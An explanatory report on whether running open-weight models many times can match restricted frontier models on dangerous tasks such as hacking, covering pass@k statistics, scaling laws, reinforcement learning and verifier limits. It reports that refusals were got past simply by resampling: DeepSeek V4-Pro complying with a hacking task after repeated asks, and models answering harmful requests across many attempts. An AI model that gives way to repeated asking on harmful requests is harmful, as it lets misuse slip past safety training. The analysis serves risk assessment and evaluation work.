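# Can repeated sampling with open-weight models close the gap to restricted frontier AI capabilities?

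## What would it mean for repeated sampling to close the gap?

Repeated sampling means running an AI model many times on the same task and using the best attempt, or the first one that succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will usually fail on a single try, but with several hundred tries and some way to recognise a successful one, it may do as well as a much stronger model. Most uses of the technique are harmless. It matters for safety because some AI developers restrict access to their most capable models, which they think could help with serious harm such as hacking or biological weapons. Anyone can download a somewhat weaker model and run it as often as they can afford. If enough runs make up for the weakness, restricting the stronger model protects much less than it appears to.

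A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Any sufficiently powerful computer that holds the weights can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private and users send requests through an interface the developer controls.

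Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital or a bank run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can later change or withdraw it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, weighs these benefits against the losses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, screen requests with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content), ban a user, repair a weak safeguard, or take the model offline. The developer permanently loses all of these options once the weights are public, because copies sit on private machines that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after publication, but someone who holds the weights can often undo it with little effort. AISI's testers did not need to undo it when DeepSeek V4-Pro,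 a Chinese open-weight model, refused a hacking task, because it complied after they asked a few more times.

A restricted model is a closed model that its developer withholds, or offers only to selected users, because of what it can do. Most closed models are not restricted, since anyone willing to pay can use them. In the best-known case, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million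 in usage credits for the work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the purpose was to let defenders start securing the most important systems before models with similar abilities became broadly available.

The plan therefore assumed from the start that the head start would run out. Anthropic could also change the plan later, because the partners used the model over an interface and never held its weights. In October 2026 it moved them into a wider programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

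### When a developer calls a model dangerous

Developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government calls for extra protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws and build working exploits (methods of attack that use a flaw) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

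OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still applying the two conditions in September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI then released Astra broadly but at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. A restriction can therefore cover only some uses of a model.

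The other example is the threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the weapons could do catastrophic damage. For models that cross it, Anthropic commits to maintain classifiers, control which trusted users may bypass them, and protect the weights from theft.

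Neither definition specifies how many attempts the model may have or what they may cost. An open-weight model that builds a working exploit once in ten thousand runs can, in some sense, build it, but a tester who stops early may place it below the threshold. The thresholds for hacking and weapons have no cost limit, although a threshold can include one. Anthropic, for example, considers AI research automated if, among other possibilities, its models could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

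### Three ways to spend compute

A model's answer depends on both training compute, which the developer uses to make the model, and inference compute, which a user needs to run it. People usually measure inference compute in dollars or in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the training compute for free and pays only for inference, which can be very cheap. At advertised prices, AISI put a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about seventy DeepSeek runs.

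The value of seventy runs depends on how one uses them. Suppose a small program checks passwords by comparing the typed password with the stored one letter by letter. It stops when the typed letters run out and opens the account if it has found no mismatch. A separate line refuses an empty password. The error is that the correct first letter alone opens the account. A model has to open the account without knowing the password, and it may read the code and run the program.

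With *many independent attempts*, the user starts the model a thousand times with the same instructions, and no run has access to the others' work. Most runs may follow a false lead, such as trying very long passwords. A few find where the comparison stops, and one of those then tries single letters. The runs can all happen at once, and the user needs only a final check, in this case whether the account opened. The drawback is wasted work, since run 900 may repeat the mistake of run 3.

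*One longer attempt.* The user gives a single run a much bigger token budget. The model tries a very long password, fails, and drops the idea. It adds a line to the program that prints each comparison, sees that the comparisons end early, tries an empty password, runs into the line that rejects it, and tries one letter. Each step uses what the earlier steps revealed. But a run can also settle on a wrong idea near the start and spend the whole budget on it.

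In *search that builds on partial results*, a controlling program starts ten short runs and collects the most promising finding from each. One run finds that the password comparison stops early, and another finds that the program refuses empty passwords. The controlling program keeps these two notes, discards the other eight, and starts ten new runs with both notes. One of the new runs tries single letters. The first round was useful even though none of its runs solved the task. However, this kind of search needs a way to judge unfinished work, and nothing in the password program shows that those two notes are better than the others.

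Strictly speaking, only independent attempts count as repeated sampling, and they do not always substitute for a longer single attempt. AISI's tests use both. AISI gave each model five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens for its short hacking tasks. It allowed 100 million tokens in a single run for its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through. One of these ranges has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Forty attempts of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but each attempt starts again from the first step.

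Real campaigns combine methods. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate every file in a software project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. They then started separate runs on different files, beginning with the highest rated. In each run, the model read code, hypothesized a flaw and tested the hypothesis on the running program. A final run of the model filtered the reports. About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but, as they point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. These figures show how large a search can be for modest money, but they are a poor measure of what repetition alone achieves, because the runs looked at different files and the ratings determined which files came first.

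### A fixed level or a moving frontier

"Closing the gap" can mean that an open-weight model, with enough attempts, reaches a fixed level of danger, such as one of the thresholds above. It can also mean that the model matches the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at the time. People who argue about restricted models often switch between these meanings, but repeated sampling could close the gap in one sense and not the other.

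Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous once it can break into 10 of 100 well-defended programs. An open-weight model breaks into 2 with one attempt at each program and 12 with a thousand, so repeated sampling takes it past that fixed level. It also matches what a restricted model achieves with one attempt at each program, which is 12. But anyone with access to the restricted model can run it a thousand times too, and it then breaks into 40. The gap between the two models therefore grows from 10 programs to 28 when both get a thousand attempts instead of one.

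The gap can close on a test that the restricted model already solves completely, because extra attempts can't raise its score and a weaker model can catch up. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. An open-weight model that reached 100% after many attempts would tie with Astra on that test, but the tie wouldn't show how the two compare on harder tasks.

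The frontier also moves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that between early 2023 and mid-2025, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete half the time doubled about every eight months or faster, where length is the time a human expert would need. Even if a fixed number of extra attempts closes the gap at one point, the gap will open again as the best models improve.

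Thresholds, by contrast, mostly stay fixed. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline doesn't change when better models appear. This seems right for biology, because a weapon built with an open-weight model's help would be just as deadly even if a restricted model could have designed a worse one. Hacking is less clear-cut, since defenders with a stronger model can find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker one reaches them. OpenAI's wording refers to "hardened" systems, and how hardened those are depends partly on what defenders have done with frontier models in the meantime. So in hacking, the gap to the frontier still matters after an open-weight model has become dangerous by an earlier year's standards.

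An open-weight model could also match the frontier without reaching a dangerous level of capability. This would have been true of one that equalled OpenAI's best models in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking.

### More attempts or newer models

Open-weight models also improve without repeated sampling, because developers keep publishing new ones. AISI gave open and closed models the same number of attempts and the same token limits on its short tasks, so the four-to-seven-month lag it found reflects the models themselves and includes no benefit from running the open ones more often. An attacker can wait for a better model without spending money, whereas extra attempts cost money but can start today. The next open-weight model can be better at hacking even if its developer has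 no interest in hacking. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

This makes some demonstrations hard to interpret. Suppose someone runs an open-weight model from December 2026 a thousand times and reproduces something that only Mythos Preview could do in April. The success may be due to repeated sampling or to eight months of progress. To find out which, one would run the December model once, and run an open-weight model that was already available in April a thousand times. If the December model succeeds on its single run, the thousand attempts were unnecessary. If the April model succeeds in any of its thousand runs, repeated sampling could already have reproduced the capability on the day Anthropic announced the restriction.

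Even that comparison can mislead if the software around the model has changed. Models that carry out long tasks run inside a scaffold, a program that gives them tools and breaks the work into parts. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, AISI found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over that of the strongest model with a basic scaffold. A fair test of repeated sampling has to keep the model and scaffold the same and change only the number of attempts.

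## How fast does success rise with the number of attempts?

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time it tries, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is the remainder:

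pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63% and five hundred give 99.3%. The first few attempts each add almost a full percentage point. Later ones add less, because an attempt only matters if all the earlier ones failed.

Now take a stronger model that solves the same task with probability q on a single attempt. To find how many attempts the weaker model needs to match it, set pass@k equal to q and solve for k:

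k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 1% and q = 50%, the formula gives 68.97, so the weaker model needs 69 attempts. It needs 230 to match a model that succeeds 90% of the time, and 459 to match one that succeeds 99% of the time. When p is small, a model with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts. At p = 0.1%, matching 50% takes 693 attempts, and at p = 0 no number of attempts is enough.

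However many attempts the stronger model makes, the weaker one needs a fixed multiple of that number to match it, about 69 in the example. That multiple is close to the price ratio between Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so with these invented success rates the two would be about equally good value.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

Nobody knows p in advance. A tester makes n attempts, counts c successes, and could simply put c/n in place of p. That gives answers that are too low on average, because the pass@k curve flattens as p rises: overestimating p adds less to pass@k than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. The standard estimator avoids this. It considers every possible way of picking k of the n recorded attempts, and takes the share of those picks that include at least one success:

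estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Say 2 of 20 attempts succeeded and the tester wants pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 8,568 of those sets contain only failures, so the estimate is 44.7%. Putting c/n into the first formula gives 41.0%.

The estimator only works for k up to n. It also returns zero for every k if no attempt succeeded. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that the true success rate may not be zero in that case. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 13% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, so a hundred failures on a dangerous task don't show that the model can't do it.

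### Why the average success rate is not enough

Developers usually report a model's average score on a benchmark. Coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, depends on how the success rate varies from task to task. The three invented benchmarks below all have an average single-attempt success rate of 10%.

| Success rates of the tasks | Coverage after 1 attempt | After 50 | After 1,000 |
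|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 10% | 10% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Half have p = 19.9%, half have p = 0.1% | 10% | 52% | 82% |
| One task in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The 10% average alone doesn't show which row applies. For a given average, coverage is always lower when tasks vary in difficulty than when they are equally hard, so putting benchmark averages into the matching formula overestimates what repeated sampling can do. The formula gives seven attempts for a 10% model to match a 50% model, but on the third benchmark the weaker model never matches it.

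### What happened when people tried it

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, later measured the effect of repeated attempts across a range of tasks and models. Two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). A third, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Each of these attempts was a complete session of exploring and editing the code.

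With one attempt each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the open-weight models on all five sets. With enough attempts, all three open-weight models passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. On SWE-bench Lite, repeated attempts raised DeepSeek's model from 15.9% to 56%, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. That system used a different scaffold, so the comparison is not quite fair. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues in five attempts, against 24.0% for GPT-4o and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. Because the closed models got only one attempt, these results don't show whether the open-weight models would have kept up if the closed models had also had repeated attempts.

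Some very weak models improved the most. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, and Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

All these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, whether or not the user could have identified that attempt. For the word problems and MATH, an attempt only needed the correct final number to count as right, so some successes may be lucky guesses.

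In many cases Brown and colleagues could describe the growth in coverage c with an exponentiated power law:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures (15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250) has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and would give coverage of about 70% after 2,500 attempts. The fits were less exact than the laws that relate a model's quality to its training compute, and one of the fits for the formal proofs was clearly off.

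Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways, when attempts were plotted on a logarithmic scale. This shift means that the smaller model needs a constant multiple of the larger one's attempts to match its success rate. The exchange rate from the single-task formula therefore also applies to a whole benchmark, but they only showed this within families, and an open-weight model and a restricted one usually come from different developers.

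### Where the power law comes from

The fitted power law is puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at any one task falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, every further attempt multiplies that chance by 1 − p. Under a power law, failures fall much more slowly, by a constant factor for each *tenfold increase* in attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to the mix of easy and hard tasks.

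In a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at p = 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, ten attempts solve most of the first group and few of the others. A hundred attempts solve nearly all of the first group and most of the second, and a thousand solve nearly all of the first two and most of the third. Coverage after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts is 19%, 43%, 68% and 91%. The chance of solving any single task goes from low to nearly certain over about a hundredfold increase in attempts, but coverage of the whole benchmark climbs steadily because each tenfold increase solves most of the next group.

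If tasks' success rates per attempt, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Reducing that share to 1% takes 99 attempts, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that only tasks with p close to zero matter in the long run. If the density of tasks near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), for some positive b, then −ln(coverage) falls in proportion to k^(−b), where coverage is the share of tasks solved. When coverage is high, −ln(coverage) nearly equals the unsolved share. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. When b is small, many tasks have success rates near zero and coverage rises slowly.

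They checked this on the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to get well-known models to answer 159 harmful requests. Success on each problem and request followed its own exponential, and the averages followed power laws, except for Llama 3 8B's, which rose faster than any power law. That model answered every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard cases slowed the rise.

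Under a law of this kind, success always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so the law can't describe a benchmark on which some tasks have p = 0. CodeContests may be such a benchmark. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) found in the published records of Brown and colleagues that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, but on only 2 of 128 MATH problems. The records don't show whether the model would solve those 87 problems after a million attempts or never.

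### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testers want to estimate the success rate at a thousand attempts without running them all. The usual method is to compute coverage for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why this works badly. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the curve may follow a different law at small k than at large k. Some of the lines they fitted predicted success rates above 100%.

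They instead estimate how difficulty is distributed across tasks. They assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each task. From that curve, they can calculate coverage for any k. They also make most of their attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes, since it matters little for large k whether an easy task has p = 25% or 75%. In tests against records of 10,000 attempts per problem, these forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods. But they only apply when every attempt starts afresh, not when a model learns from its failures.

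Singh and Singh prove a limit on all such forecasts. Except in special cases, results from n attempts per task determine average coverage only up to n attempts, however many tasks the benchmark has. For example, a task that a model has a 0.2% chance of solving on each attempt has a 97% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts, so it usually looks the same as an impossible task. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the model has an 86% chance of solving it at least once. Adding more tasks gives a more precise count of those that failed 16 times, but doesn't separate the solvable ones from the impossible ones.

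Forecasts based on few attempts can be very uncertain. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the results from 16 attempts per problem are consistent with an unsolved share between 0.003% and 7.6% after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to between 3.08% and 3.19%. The estimate from the longer records is 3.1%. Both ranges leave out the noise from using only 128 problems, so a real tester would be less certain. The beta-distribution forecast from 64 attempts somewhat overestimated the unsolved share on MATH and CodeContests. On GSM8K, its estimate was about 200 times too low, because nearly all the remaining failures came from one unusually hard problem.

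Results from a few attempts are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would show a dangerous capability given many more. AISI's five attempts per short hacking task are enough to calculate pass@5, but estimating pass@1000 would require an assumption about the hardest tasks, which matter most when judging whether an open-weight model could cross a threshold.

### Does training add new abilities or make old ones reliable?

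A stronger model may succeed more often on tasks that a weaker model sometimes solves, or it may solve tasks that the weaker model never solves. A model's reach is the set of tasks it can solve at all. Repeated sampling can make up for a low success rate but not for a lack of reach, so it matters whether training advanced models raises their success rate or extends their reach.

Much of that training is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook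 them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

The base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning, so luck doesn't seem to explain the result. They concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written-out solutions, did widen that range.

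Later work mostly confirms the pattern but disputes the conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the drop in pass@256 to training for too long. A problem that a model solves once in eight tries is almost certain to be solved within 256, so further practice on it can barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's attempts more alike. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, their model's single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. With this usual method of training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more were lost. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's,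 so reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model is able to solve.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses fall on problems the base model rarely solves. Repeated sampling is most useful on these problems. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a batch of eight contains no success 92% of the time, so training seldom reinforces the rare solution, and changes that help with other problems can wipe it out.

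Two other studies give results closer to Yue and colleagues' original claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though these are school-level problems that most models can solve. Milletarì and Kundu tested a newer model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on about 500 business tasks that require using software tools. Extra reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. The difference was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost disappeared at twenty, but the original model did not overtake the trained one.

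Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and far less training than a leading developer can afford. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems that its base model can't solve even with many attempts. The results therefore can't show how much of a restricted model's lead comes from reliability. The general improvements that Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview's hacking skill could be in either reliability or reach.

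If the restricted model leads mostly because it solves the same problems more reliably, single-attempt scores exaggerate its lead for anyone who can make a hundred attempts. That person may even do better with an earlier version of an open-weight model than with the version that scores highest on a single attempt, if the developer has published both, as Alibaba did with the Qwen2.5 models that Yue and colleagues used. If the restricted model leads because it solves problems the open-weight model can't solve even with many attempts, the open-weight model needs further training. Distillation is one option, but it requires solutions written by the stronger model, and most people can't collect those when the developer restricts access.

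## How can a correct answer be found among many attempts?

High coverage is of little use without a way to tell which attempt is right. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem without knowing the solution, the share they got right rose over the same range from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. With 10,000 attempts, the selection method chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems even though the model had produced the correct one.

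A verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a program, another model or a person, and it can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). More attempts don't get rid of false positives. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false negatives matter less, because the user can keep making attempts until the verifier accepts a correct answer.

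### Kinds of verifier

The most direct way to check an attempt is to run it. In the password example, the account either opens or stays locked. But running a program only shows what it did under those conditions. One task in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) is to speed up a database query without changing its results. In one attempt, the model waited five minutes for the slow original to finish on the real database, then compared the two outputs. In another, it built a new database and never made that comparison. Both attempts produced faster queries, but the second failed the task.

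Proof checkers such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so any proof they accept is valid. However, someone has to state the theorem in that language first, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof doesn't establish the original theorem. Also, few dangerous tasks take the form of a theorem.

Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they miss any error that those inputs don't trigger. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

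In majority voting, the user takes the most common final answer, so no judge is needed. This works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones give many different answers. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 25%, the wrong answer wins, and more attempts make that more certain. Accuracy levels off once the most common answer to each problem stops changing. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and two working exploits rarely look the same. Voting is least useful on tasks that a model solves once in hundreds of attempts, which are the tasks where repeated sampling is most attractive.

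A reward model is a language model trained to score answers, often on examples that people have compared or marked. In best-of-n, the user makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that reward models learn from inconsistent human ratings and can favour features such as length. A larger pool of attempts is also more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of best-of-n converges to the share of correct answers among those with the very top scores, and this share can be far below coverage.

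A user can also ask a general-purpose model whether an answer is correct. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which led them to reject correct answers when their own were wrong. They also missed many errors by strong models, whose wrong answers tend to follow coherently from a single early mistake. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

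Giving the judge tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, helps on some tasks. In *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025), tools raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 73% to 86% on MATH, but only from 53% to 56% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Human experts can judge work that no program can check, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. An expert who spends ten minutes on each answer would need about 42 working weeks to get through 10,000 answers. A novice who wants a model's help because they lack expertise can't judge the answers themselves.

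### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Out of N attempts, it accepts about Np right answers and N(1 − p)f wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

Np / (Np + N(1 − p)f) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Extra attempts produce more accepted answers, but those answers are no more likely to be right, because the number of attempts, N, cancels out. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%) and the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, about 50% of accepted answers are right. If the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, that share falls to 9%. In 100,000 attempts, the verifier would then accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. To raise the share to 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

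Coverage does not reflect this problem. After 1,000 attempts at p = 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is right, but a user who picks one of the accepted answers at random has only a 9% chance of picking a right one.

A second check helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first one's, because different verifiers tend to accept the same wrong answers. Two independent checks that each accept 1% of wrong answers would together accept 0.01%, and the 9% would become 91%. But when Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, a third had each been accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

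The ceiling matters most to someone who has to commit to one answer. If 9% of accepted answers are correct, someone who can try them one after another will need about 11 tries on average to find one that works. Without the verifier, the average would be 1,000 tries, so even an imperfect verifier is very useful in that case.

### Why weaker models could not catch up at programming

Stroebl and colleagues measured how much false positives hold back weaker models. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the thorough tests. Most models made 200 attempts at each HumanEval task, and all made 50 at each MBPP task.

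The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear and held across models from several developers. For some weaker models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unchecked first attempts, so these models can't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they make.

This happens even though weaker models' wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests. Using the same collection of programs, Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. Suppose the weak model is right in 5% of attempts and the strong one in 85% (both figures are invented). By the formula, 78% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with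 95% of the strong model's. The weak model's 78% is also below the strong model's 85% accuracy without any tests.

Imperfect tests limit accuracy much more on hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues approximate Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval with two groups of tasks. The model solves the easy tasks, 58% of the total, in 87% of attempts, and the hard ones in 13%. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs, so 96% of accepted programs are right on the easy tasks but only 37% on the hard ones. Unlimited attempts would raise the model's overall accuracy from 56% to 72%, or to 100% if the tests were perfect.

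They also calculated how many attempts to make when accepting a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, an accepted wrong one lost points, and computation carried no penalty. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a ten-point penalty, their simplified calculation gave a best number of zero for almost every model. After the first few attempts, mostly hard tasks remain, and on those an accepted program is often wrong. With smaller penalties, some models could usefully make many more attempts.

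These limits depend on the quality of the tests. The differences between models came largely from tasks with poor tests and would disappear with perfect tests. The penalties are also more appropriate for a company that might ship faulty software than for an attacker, who can test an exploit privately and discard it if it fails.

### Combining weak verifiers

Combining many verifiers can reduce false positives. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses 33 open-weight reward models and model judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Simply averaging verifiers' scores works badly because poor verifiers make the average less reliable. Choosing answers by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave the right one 69.1% of the time, barely better than taking the answering model's first attempt.

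Weaver instead drops the worst verifiers and weights the rest by their estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree with each other. If they make their mistakes independently, two accurate verifiers will agree more often than two poor ones. The method needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the model is right.

The main experiment compares Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, with o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model from early 2025 that had much more training in reasoning. Llama made 100 attempts at each question.

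| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Llama, majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama, top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama, Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Llama, perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
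| o3-mini, one attempt | 94.4% | 74.0% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

With Weaver, the open-weight model slightly outperformed o3-mini on average, without retraining or using a closed model as a judge. Running all 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a small model trained to reproduce their combined output kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

This is compatible with the ceiling, since a better verifier raises the ceiling by accepting fewer wrong answers. The conditions were also favourable, because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and Llama's first attempt was right on 43% to 83% of the questions. On AIMO 2024, a set of competition problems where few attempts were correct, Weaver had trouble finding the correct ones. A dangerous task that an open-weight model solves once in a thousand attempts is more like AIMO than MMLU.

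Weaver's advantage may not carry over to other sets of questions either. Iyengar applied its published scores to answers by Llama 3.1 70B on a larger set of GPQA questions. The top-scored answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when a single randomly chosen judge accepted or rejected answers.

### Spending more compute on checking

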